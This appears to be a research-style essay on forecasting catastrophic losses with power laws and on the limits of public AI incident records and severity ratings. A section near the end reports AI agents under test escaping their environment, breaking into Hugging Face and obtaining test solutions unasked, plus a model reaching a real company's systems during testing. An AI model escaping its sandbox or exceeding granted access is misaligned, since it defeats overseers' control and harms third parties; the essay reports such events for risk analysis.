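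They also proposed an explanation for the exponent. The sizes of organisations roughly follow Zipf's law, so the share with at least S members or customers is proportional to 1/S. The largest possible breach grows as about S^1.3. A breach of size V therefore requires an organisation whose size is at least proportional to V^(1/1.3), and the share of organisations that large is proportional to V^(−1/1.3), or about V^(−0.77). This exponent is within the margin of error of the measured one. The explanation suggests that the sizes of organisations help determine the severity of breaches, and that the power law must end at the number of records the largest organisation holds.

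With a tail exponent of 0.7, a record ten times as long typically contains about 27 times as many stolen identities. Maillart and Sornette inferred that personal data would become less and less secure.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, found that a log-normal distribution described the sizes of US data breaches and that neither size nor frequency had increased over a decade. Breaches could seem to be getting worse because heavy tails produce occasional record-breaking ones even when there is no upward trend. The paper put the chance of a breach of at least 10 million records in the following year at 31%. One year's outcome is not enough to judge whether that estimate was good.

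### A cyber catastrophe once in 206 years

The forecast by Henderson and colleagues is too recent to check against later events, but its steps can be tested. They started from a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years. The list was too short for a good fit, so they added smaller events. They used a language model to help sort insurance claims from 2020–2024 into isolated losses and losses with a common cause, and traced more than 5,000 claims to over 150 shared events. A manual check of 300 of these claims found four errors.

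The insurance data did not give each event's full economic loss, so Henderson and colleagues ranked events by the number of organisations that filed a claim, giving more weight to years with fewer claims. The largest event was the theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The fitted power law had α = 1.74 and passed the standard test with a p-value of 0.52. A log-normal and a power law with a cut-off both fitted slightly better, but not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They then fitted it to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaged the return periods.

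| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.2 | 3 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 times | 906 | 4,486 |

The forecast in the second row can already be compared with history, and it fits poorly. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the forecast implies about one event of $10 billion or more in 28 years, but the list of catastrophes contains nine between 1998 and 2026. If such events were independent and came once in 28 years on average, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million.

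Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on the list occurred between 1998 and 2004. They also point out that only one event since 2005 was ten times larger than CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which cost $1.7 billion. This defence may be right, but it is inconsistent with stationarity, the assumption that the distribution of losses stays the same over time. If the early 2000s were so much worse than the years since, a fit to 2020–2024 describes a calm period, and an insurer cannot use that fit to predict how long the calm will last.

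Using the number of victims as a stand-in for losses creates another problem. If loss grows as the number of victims to the power γ, the tail exponent for losses is 0.74/γ, which equals 0.74 only if loss is proportional to the number of victims. A loss 100 times larger is 30 times rarer when γ is 1, but only 14 times rarer when γ is 1.3 and 71 times rarer when it is 0.8. Random variation around the relationship would matter less, since it mostly shifts the line without changing its slope. There are too few known catastrophes to estimate γ precisely. CrowdStrike caused the largest loss of the four but ranked third by victims, and an attack on the software company CDK Global ranked seventh although it cost about $1 billion. The number of victims in the claims data also cannot exceed the number of insured organisations.

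The 206-year average is itself misleading because a few fits with very long return periods pull it up. Its standard deviation is three times as large. If the return periods followed a log-normal distribution with this average and standard deviation, half of them would be below 65 years. The average annual chance across the fits would be about 5%, ten times the chance implied by a 206-year return period. An insurer needs that average annual chance, which depends mostly on the fits with short return periods.

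The last row is inconsistent with the others. In any one power-law fit, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the return period by the same factor. Averaging many fits gives the steepest ones more weight as size increases, so the factor can only rise. The factor is 7.4 between the second and third rows, so the return period in the last row should be at least 1,500 years, but the published figure is 906.

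An α of 1.74 also implies an infinite mean. Henderson and colleagues set MOVEit's cost at $2 billion for their worst case, so an event 100 times larger would cost $200 billion. They consider this a severe but manageable loss, because two natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more. But the price of insurance also depends on larger losses. If events of at least $2 billion come every 4.2 years and no event can cost more than $200 billion, these events cost about $3 billion a year on average. The average rises to about $7 billion with a ceiling of $2 trillion, and to over $13 billion with a ceiling of $20 trillion. We cannot tell from the claims data which ceiling is right.

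Henderson and colleagues do give a reason to expect a lighter tail. People react to an attack while it is spreading. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, companies that heard about it shut down their computers before it reached them. Such reactions could stop the largest outbreaks early, although they would do little against a fault that hits every machine at once.

### Catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity

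For *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to compile 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. The 2% annual rate is based on the 11 of those 17 that have occurred since 1500, and the forecast for deadlier events uses a tail exponent of about 1.

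That exponent is uncertain. Even if the fit used all 17 events, its standard error would be 0.24. Events ten times as deadly could then be 3 to 30 times rarer, and the chance of one in the next 25 years could be from 2% to 14%, compared with Steinhardt's estimate of 5%.

Below 1%, events are less common than the line predicts, and Steinhardt offers two explanations. The true distribution may be log-normal, in which case the line probably overestimates the chance of the very largest events. Or historians may have missed many of the smaller catastrophes, in which case the line could still be right. The recorded number of catastrophes rises sharply between 1850 and 1950, which Steinhardt suspects is mostly due to better records. That supports the idea that smaller catastrophes were missed, but it doesn't rule out a log-normal distribution.

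The rate of famines and wars may also have changed. Two statistical tests found no sign of a change between 1500 and 1900, but the number of great famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and the number of major wars fell from five to one. Steinhardt thinks better food production may have reduced famines permanently, while the decline in wars may depend on a political order that is now weakening.

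Steinhardt nevertheless expects AI to raise the rate of catastrophes. Past catastrophes and extinctions mostly came from huge natural events, self-replicating organisms that met no adapted defences, and coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train them to coordinate in much larger groups than humans can. They might also seek power, and job losses could cause political unrest. However, no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale, and AI could help prevent famines.

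The historical line gives a 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points for AI as a new cause. Two-thirds of the total therefore rests on an argument about AI, and the list of past catastrophes has no AI events from which to estimate that share.

### Where extrapolation worked

The estimates for an attack the size of 11 September are the most reliable of these forecasts, partly because nearly a thousand attacks lay above the threshold. The attack was only 5.5 times deadlier than the next deadliest, so the choice of curve mattered less than it would for an event a hundred times beyond the record. The probability that a single attack would be this size was about three times as high under the power law as under the log-normal. The database also recorded deaths directly, so the fit didn't need a proxy for harm.

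The share of terrorist attacks that were severe held steady while the number of attacks rose twentyfold, so Clauset and Woodard could estimate the size distribution from past attacks and treat the number of attacks separately. A forecaster can do the same for nuclear power by counting accidents per reactor and multiplying by the number of reactors expected to run. But the accident rate per reactor fell after Chernobyl and the costs of accidents changed after Three Mile Island, so a forecaster would have had to notice both changes and estimate the new rate and costs from the few accidents that followed.

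## What AI incident records measure

The terrorism forecasts relied on a death count for every attack. None of the main public records of AI incidents has a comparable figure for every entry. These records mostly contain news reports, types of harm and severity ratings, and a standard power-law fit cannot use any of these.

### Three public records

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Each entry usually covers one event and the reports about it. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article, and human editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

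The AI Incident Database has more than doubled in size since *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents. In mid-November 2026 its newest entry was number 1828. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new entries for February to April 2026, and Atherton counts 148 for the next three months. Some of these entries describe older events, which Atherton found by searching Balkan news sources for incidents the database had missed.

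The entries vary widely in scale. In one from November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall and hurt nobody. In another, a Taiwanese romance scam ring allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them and rate their severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents.

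The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. In November 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. In the spring, hazards made up 37% of the 14,530 entries then listed.

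Each entry in the monitor lists the types of harm but not the amount, so an analyst can count the entries but cannot rank them by severity. The label "Economic/Property" applies to an AI system's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. It also applies to a fraudster's forged £154 million takeover bid and to a prediction that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years.

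### Severity levels without a unit

Only the tracker rates the severity of nearly every incident in its collection. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool originally worked. A language model summarised the reports on an incident and identified the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The current scale, set out in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. Each category has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

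These levels are ordinal, so they rank incidents without measuring their size. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not by any fixed factor. The maximum-likelihood formula for α requires the ratio of each incident's size to the threshold, which can't be calculated from levels.

Cut-offs in dollars or deaths could give rough sizes for incidents. The research group MIT FutureTech published such cut-offs for a survey of experts, basing them partly on Mylius's scale. The tracker's cut-offs may differ.

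| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None, or minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

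The levels are unevenly spaced. Level 3 covers a hundredfold range of deaths and level 4 a ten-thousandfold range, while a loss of $50 billion does not fit into any level. Pooling the categories would not help, because Mylius does not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another. For example, a privacy breach affecting more than a million people is also at level 4.

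With reliable cut-offs, an analyst could still make a crude fit from the counts. Suppose 100 incidents cost at least $1 million and ten of them cost at least $100 million. Raising the cut-off a hundredfold leaves a tenth of the incidents, so the tail exponent is 0.5. But a power law can be fitted to any two such counts, so they cannot show whether costs follow one. Testing that would take at least one more count, such as the number of incidents above $10 billion, and there may be only one such incident or none.

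The ratings have problems at both ends of the scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents that the tracker had rated by 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1, the lowest positive level, and only ten were rated 5, the highest. Level 1, labelled "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the ratings do not show how many of the 1,166 cost anyone money.

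Under MIT FutureTech's cut-offs, the ten incidents with the highest ratings would each have cost at least $100 billion, which is implausible. Either the tracker's top level starts at a much lower amount or some of the ratings are wrong.

Results can also depend on how many levels a scale has. In the experiment on language-model errors, Wang ranked the models by the slope of their error severity on a nine-level scale, then repeated the ranking with coarser scales. The correlation with the original ranking was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, the number the tracker uses.

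### Errors in the ratings

In April 2025 Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. A few were much further off, sometimes because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Errors were more common in categories that depend on the wording of the reports than in those with numerical criteria.

The tool has improved since then, but the evidence on its accuracy is still limited. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the tool's ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and says it will publish the details in an article. On its overview page, however, it still describes a systematic validation study as unfinished.

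Agreement between two experts may also be a low standard. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between human coders on 150 of them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the coders scored 0.58 on which incidents to flag for their worst-case risk. They agreed more on the category of harm, scoring 0.73 on a similar scale. If human coders differ this much about how bad an incident could have been, a tool can match their level of agreement and still be unreliable for the few most severe incidents.

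Rating errors make severe incidents look more common than they are, even when ratings are too high as often as they are too low. Suppose 1,000 incidents belong at level 1, 100 at level 2 and ten at level 3. The tool rates 80% of them correctly, 9% one level too high, 9% one level too low, 1% two levels too high and 1% two levels too low. Level 3 then contains 27 incidents: eight that belong there, nine from level 2 and ten from level 1. This happens because there are so many milder incidents that the small share rated too high outnumbers the truly severe ones.

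The bias is worse if a tool tends to exaggerate. In Wang's experiment, a manual check found that about a third of the language models' mid-scale ratings were too high, compared with 14% of the human raters'. Wang's models rated factual errors rather than incidents, so the tracker may not have the same tendency, but its spot-checks should count ratings that are too high separately from those that are too low.

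An earlier scale relied entirely on human annotators. Two, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, independently classified each of about 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 of these as negligible and six as severe. But "severe" covers incidents in which a small number of people died or almost died, so the scale is unsuitable for estimating how often harm of a given size occurs.

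### One entry, many harms

A severity distribution also depends on what counts as one incident. The Taiwanese romance scam cost its victims at least $28 million in total, but only about $1,400 each on average. If the scam is recorded as a single incident, it belongs at level 3 of MIT FutureTech's financial scale and adds a point far out in the tail. Recording each victim separately would instead produce more than 20,000 incidents, most of them probably at level 1 and none far out in the tail.

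Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to estimate how many conversations a year involve a chatbot that encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database for US cases and estimate how many such conversations each entry represented. For 2024 it found two entries, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations in total.

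Nearly all of that increase came from two of the 12 entries. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Six entries described individual people, three described safety tests, and the last was about a warning from the American Psychological Association. An exponent fitted to the tail of these 12 sizes would depend almost entirely on the first two entries, which each summarize many cases. Even the combined size of the 12 entries is uncertain by a factor of 11.

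The OECD's monitor returned 77 matching entries for 2025 on the same question, but only three cases, involving four people, remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles. Duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a death, the lawsuit months later and the eventual trial can appear as three incidents.

Both records also miss most such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues used figures on chatbot use and OpenAI's safety data to estimate that about four million took place in the United States in 2025. That is at least 36 times as many as the database entries represent. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but the gap is far too large for an error in this assumption alone to explain.

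### What counts as AI

The largest death toll in the record depends on how broadly one defines AI. Entry 3 in the tracker's data is a 2018 airliner crash, rated 4 for direct physical harm. According to Giudici and colleagues, the data cover "AI, algorithmic, or automated systems", and an aircraft's automated controls fit that description even if they involve no machine learning. Someone forecasting the dangers of language models would have good reason to leave the crash out. *Lessons for Editors* describes "AI incident" as a fairly new term with an ambiguous definition, so neither including nor excluding the crash is clearly wrong.

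One such decision can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a record contains 50 incidents above the threshold and has a fitted tail exponent of 1.5. Adding a single incident 200 times as large as the threshold lowers the exponent to 1.32, which raises the expected number of incidents at least 10,000 times as large as the threshold about fivefold.

Even if the crash belonged in the record, it would be a poor guide to the tail. The severity of the largest accidents involving aircraft controls depends on how many people an aircraft carries, which has no bearing on how many people a faulty chatbot or an AI-assisted cyberattack could harm.

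### Concentration indices

Some researchers accept that the ratings have no unit and use them to compare categories of harm instead. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary or inconsistent, and propose an index that uses only the order of the levels. The index is based on the share of incidents at or below each level, and it is higher when more incidents have high ratings. They applied it to AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, and found the highest values for political and physical harms.

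Giudici and colleagues calculated the same index for the tracker's data. For direct harm, it was highest for toxic or malicious content, at 0.359, and lowest for environmental damage, at 0.250. Their second approach combines the ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the language model inferred from the reports. One of the new indices reversed the order of all ten categories, apart from one neighbouring pair, so that environmental damage came first and toxic or malicious content last.

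The reversal occurs because the new index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels, regardless of whether they are concentrated at the top or the bottom. If every incident were rated 1 for all three forms of harm, the formula would give 0.462, and the figure for environmental damage is 0.461. Environmental damage leads the ranking because almost all of its ratings are at the bottom of the scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* notes that only one incident is rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

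Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity or more victims, but they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer attention when governments or companies set priorities. The index does not support this suggestion, since a category can have the highest value because it is almost harmless.

Neither index can replace an exponent, because neither measures how much rarer an incident becomes when the harm is ten times greater. Both would be the same whether level 5 began at $1 million or at $100 billion, as long as each incident kept its rating.

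### Forecasts of counts

The number of incidents is easier to forecast than their severity because a count requires only dates. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses monthly totals from the OECD's monitor, which rose from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The paper projects these totals to 2030 using exponential smoothing, which gives recent months more weight. The projected monthly total reaches about 1,000 in the average scenario and more than 2,500 in the worst, but falls after 2025 in the best.

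The monitor's total grew by about 4,400 entries between spring and mid-November 2026, or roughly 700 a month. That is below the early 2024 peak, which is some evidence against the fastest growth. But these totals include hazards and duplicates. In the self-harm example, only three cases remained from 77 entries, so a forecast of entries partly predicts how often newspapers will write about AI going wrong.

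Cebrian and colleagues assumed a power law when they simulated how a regulator might handle many reports about AI risks. They drew the potential damage of each report from a distribution with a tail exponent of 3 for reports from ordinary users, 2 for those from organised public testing and 1.5 for those from experts. With these exponents, a risk ten times as damaging is 1,000 times rarer among users' reports but only about 32 times rarer among experts'. They chose the exponents to resemble what earlier studies had described and did not estimate them from incidents, so the exponents are not evidence that the harm from AI follows a power law.

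As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a power-law fit to the severity of recorded AI incidents. The closest work is Wang's study of language-model errors and the fit to cyber events by Henderson and colleagues, who could estimate an exponent because they had a victim count for each event.

### The data that a fit would need

Fitting a power law to AI incidents would require a severity figure for each incident, in one unit such as deaths, dollars or people harmed. The records would have to distinguish incidents that caused no harm of that type from incidents where nobody knows the amount. They would also need fixed rules for what counts as AI and what counts as one incident, and would have to exclude general articles that summarise many cases. Since one fault can cause many incidents, each entry should also identify the underlying fault, so that analysts don't treat related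 incidents as independent.

Deaths are probably the most practical unit, because people can count them and news reports usually mention them. Eight of the roughly 100 incidents that CSET classified involved deaths. If the whole AI Incident Database had the same share, it would contain about 150 fatal incidents. That would be enough for a rough estimate of α, which takes about 50 incidents above the threshold. But if the tail exponent were 1 from a single death upwards, only about 25 of the 150 would have killed six or more people. The estimate would rest mostly on accidents with one or two deaths, which may have little in common with a catastrophe.

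Counts of people harmed would cover more kinds of incident, including scams and privacy breaches. The tracker's data have fields for the number of people, although Giudici and colleagues did not use them in their indices. The charts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected* show only how many incidents exceed 1,000 people and how many exceed one million, which again gives only two points for fitting a line. They also combine people harmed with people merely exposed to a risk. A flaw in a popular chatbot might expose millions of users and harm a handful of them, so a fit would need a separate count of the people harmed in each incident.

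## When the kinds of incident change

Even a record with a severity figure for every incident would describe only the AI systems that people have used so far. A forecast based on it assumes stationarity, meaning that the process behind the incidents stays the same. That assumption fails if the rate of incidents, the mix of kinds, or the severity tail within a kind changes. Each change has a different effect on a pooled fit, which is a single power law fitted to all the years together.

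### Rate, mix and tail

A change in the rate of incidents distorts the forecast least. Suppose the number of incidents above the threshold grows by 50% a year, from 10 in the first year to about 51 in the fifth, while α stays at 2. The fitted exponent is still right, because it depends only on how large incidents are relative to one another. But the average rate over the record is about 26 a year, and next year's rate will be about 76, so a forecast that uses the average is too low by a factor of 2.9. The forecaster can see the growth in the counts and correct for it.

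A change in the mix of incidents is harder to detect. Suppose α is 2.4 for one kind of incident and 1.6 for another, and both stay fixed. If the second kind grows from 1% to 10% of incidents, the chance that an incident is at least 10,000 times the threshold rises from about 4 to 40 in 100,000, because nearly all incidents that large are of the second kind, which has the heavier tail. Yet the pooled exponent falls only from 2.38 to 2.24, and two samples of 100 incidents could easily differ by that much by chance.

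The tail for one kind of incident changes when the same failure can do more harm than before. A chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a bad answer, but if its developer connects it to a company's bank account, the same misunderstanding can cause a mistaken payment. Older incidents of that kind then come from a different distribution than new ones, and including them in the fit makes the forecast worse.

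### A pooled forecast that is 80 times too low

Suppose α was 2.4 in the first half of a record and 2.0 in the second, with equally many incidents in each, and that it falls to 1.6 in the next period. The table gives the chance, 10,000^(−(α − 1)), that a single incident is at least 10,000 times the threshold.

| Period or method | α | Chance per 100,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the record | 2.4 | 0.25 |
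| Second half of the record | 2.0 | 10 |
| Average of the two halves | – | 5 |
| One power law fitted to the whole record | 2.17 | 2 |
| Next period | 1.6 | 400 |

The average chance over the record is about 5 in 100,000, but the chance in the next period is 4 in 1,000, about 80 times higher. Fitting one power law to the whole record gives α = 2.17 and a chance of 2 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of about 185.

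α falls by 0.4 each time, but the trend looks clear only in hindsight. If each half contains 50 incidents, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.24, so a drop of 0.4 could be chance. A forecaster who extended the trend anyway would predict an α of 1.6, with a 95% range of about 0.9 to 2.3. That range includes values below 1, which are impossible for a power law, and values at which such incidents are almost as rare as in the first half.

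### The shift toward fraud and generated media

The mix of recorded AI incidents has changed a lot in a few years. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the AI Incident Tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share that people caused intentionally also rose each year, while the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

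Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, describes the same shift. Before 2023, the systems that appeared most often in the AI Incident Database included autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, deepfake video has appeared more often than those three combined. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while total reports grew by about half each year from 2022 to 2024, so the malicious share must have roughly tripled. By June 2026, malicious use was the largest of the tracker's seven areas of risk, with 567 of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues analysed. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts reports from the OECD's much larger monitor into 14 themes, some of which have gained share of coverage while others have lost it.

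These multi-year trends are more reliable than changes from one quarter to the next. Atherton noted a "pronounced cluster" of incidents with AI agents in early 2026, when agent failures and cyberattacks made up 12 of 109 new entries. Their share fell to 11 of 148 in the next batch, but several agent incidents from late July missed that batch's cutoff. Atherton also warns that such clusters partly reflect which topics the editors were researching.

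How the shift affects the tail depends on the unit of harm. A robotaxi crash can kill only the people in or near the vehicle, but no physical limit applies to the money a scam can take. The smallest figure for a scam in Atherton's mid-2026 batch is the roughly $2,000 that a man in Indore, India, lost to a cloned voice. The largest is $75 million in proceeds linked to networks that used one scam platform. A growing share of fraud among incidents could therefore make the tail of financial losses heavier and the tail of deaths lighter, and a fit to incidents from before 2023 would predict both poorly.

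Evidence of a change in severity within a single kind of incident is much weaker. For toxic and malicious content, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that severity has risen over the past seven years, with fewer incidents rated "negligible" each year. But a change at the bottom of the scale is weak evidence about the far tail, and severity ratings are noisy. In a pilot study for MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

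### Fewer incidents per use, larger possible losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that incidents involving advanced AI are becoming rarer per use while the worst of them become more harmful. It combines four measures of incidents (news reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic) into one index, and several measures of use, such as user numbers and business spending, into another. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period.

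The ratio still falls if any one data series is left out, but its 2025 value ranges from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level, depending on the series omitted. The measures also mix actual harms with attempts that the companies blocked, and three years of data are too few to establish a trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges these limits and adds that the ratio gives no information about the distribution of losses.

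Its argument about large losses relies on individual cases. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions. Future losses could be larger because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could harm thousands of insured businesses at once.

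These cases do not prove that the tail has become heavier. The incident index rose 3.8-fold in two years, and with α = 2 that would make the largest incident about 3.8 times as large even if the distribution stayed the same. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is far bigger, but the refund was not the worst incident of its time, since a self-driving Uber test car had already killed a pedestrian in 2018. The argument about shared suppliers is stronger because a fault at one supplier can cause many losses.

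Even a small change in the tail could outweigh the fall in incidents per use. If α drops from 2 to 1.83, incidents at least 10,000 times the threshold become about five times as large a share of the total, which would cancel a fivefold fall in incidents per use. Since use grew about 19-fold in those two years, the expected number of such incidents would also have grown about 19-fold.

### Incidents with no earlier counterpart

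In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* describes how the agents found a flaw in a server that connected the test environment to outside software, reached Hugging Face's internal systems and obtained solutions to the test. They created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. Hugging Face said it had never before handled an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous agent.

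The closest earlier entry in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* dates from November 2025. A group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into about 30 targets. People chose those targets and wanted the attack to succeed, whereas nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Incidents like the break-in probably began somewhat earlier than the public record suggests. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the break-in, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. The AI Incident Database lists one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's systems during a security test. A forecaster working from the public record could not have included these earlier incidents.

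Adding the break-in to the data would hardly change a severity fit. According to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), nobody stole customer data. If severity is measured in deaths, the incident falls below any threshold and the fit excludes it. If severity is measured in financial losses, it might add one unremarkable point. Yet the incident showed that agents could carry out a whole attack without human direction, which matters more for future severity than the damage they did. The far tail of a mixture depends on the kind of incident with the heaviest tail, so a new kind could come to dominate the tail even if its first few incidents look minor.

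One reason to expect a heavier tail is that agents might help attacks spread. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. In the earlier model of a spreading worm, if adaptation halved the rate at which defenders stop outbreaks, the tail exponent would also halve. If the exponent fell from 1 to 0.5, the share of outbreaks at least 10,000 times the threshold would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The demonstration does not show how well such a worm would do against real defences.

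### Damage near a critical threshold

A system can also change abruptly after a long period without harm. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models this with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems in which a gradual change in one quantity causes a sudden jump in another. In the model, an AI system has a control parameter c that varies randomly and might represent computing power, the system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. While c is below a critical value, c*, the system stays in a safe state and does no damage. When c rises above c*, the system jumps to a different state, and the damage depends on how far it jumps.

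Heavy-tailed damage can arise if the jump becomes larger and larger as c approaches c* from above. Suppose the damage is 1/(c − c*). A value of c that is 0.1 above the critical value then causes damage of 10, and one that is 0.01 above it causes damage of 100. If c is about equally likely to land anywhere near c*, it lands within 0.01 of it a tenth as often as within 0.1. Damage at least ten times greater is therefore ten times rarer, which is a power law with a tail exponent of 1. More generally, if damage is proportional to (c − c*)^(−k), then

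P(damage ≥ y) ∝ y^(−1/k).

This derivation corrects a step in Perrier's theorem. The theorem equates the chance of damage above y with the chance that c exceeds c* by at least a small margin, which shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of damage above y would then approach the chance that c exceeds c* at all, but if damage is always finite, it must fall to zero. When damage is greatest just above c*, the largest losses occur if c exceeds c* by less than the margin.

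In Perrier's own worked example, by contrast, damage is proportional to a positive power of c − c*, so it starts near zero at the critical value and grows as c moves further past it. Damage has a power-law tail only if c does, and crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a heavy tail. If c followed a normal distribution and damage grew in proportion to c − c*, very large losses would be rarer than under any power law.

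The model uses no data, and Perrier does not specify what the control parameter would be in a real system. But the model shows how a record without damage can mislead. Suppose c is normally distributed with an average four standard deviations below c*. The chance of crossing c* is then about 3 in 100,000. If developers raise the average by one standard deviation, the chance rises to about 1 in 740, which is 43 times as high, but a record of 100 trials would probably contain no damage before or after the change. Perrier proposes monitoring such parameters and keeping them well below their critical values. That would be more useful than fitting a severity distribution, but only if someone can identify the parameter and its critical value before the first crossing.

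### Dividing by exposure

When the incident rate is changing, forecasters can calculate incidents per unit of exposure, such as miles driven or messages sent, and multiply that figure by the exposure expected from deployment plans. The rate per unit may be steadier than the raw count.

Robotaxis are a good test because California requires companies to report how many miles their autonomous vehicles drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this mileage with incidents in the AI Incident Database from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents was almost flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, so more driving may have hidden an improvement in safety. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the database's monthly counts barely tracked the collisions that companies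 had to report to the state.

Adjusting for exposure does not always remove a change. Nobody knows how often people use deepfake tools, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the popularity of eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Either deepfakes had become more harmful per use or the projects' popularity was a poor measure of use.

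The result can also depend on the denominator. When *Underwriting the Agent Economy* divides news-reported incidents by business spending on AI models, the ratio falls by 91% from 2023 to 2025. When it divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by the number of ChatGPT messages, the ratio falls by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025, partly because better detection finds more violations. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that denominator measures journalists' interest in AI rather than how much people use it.

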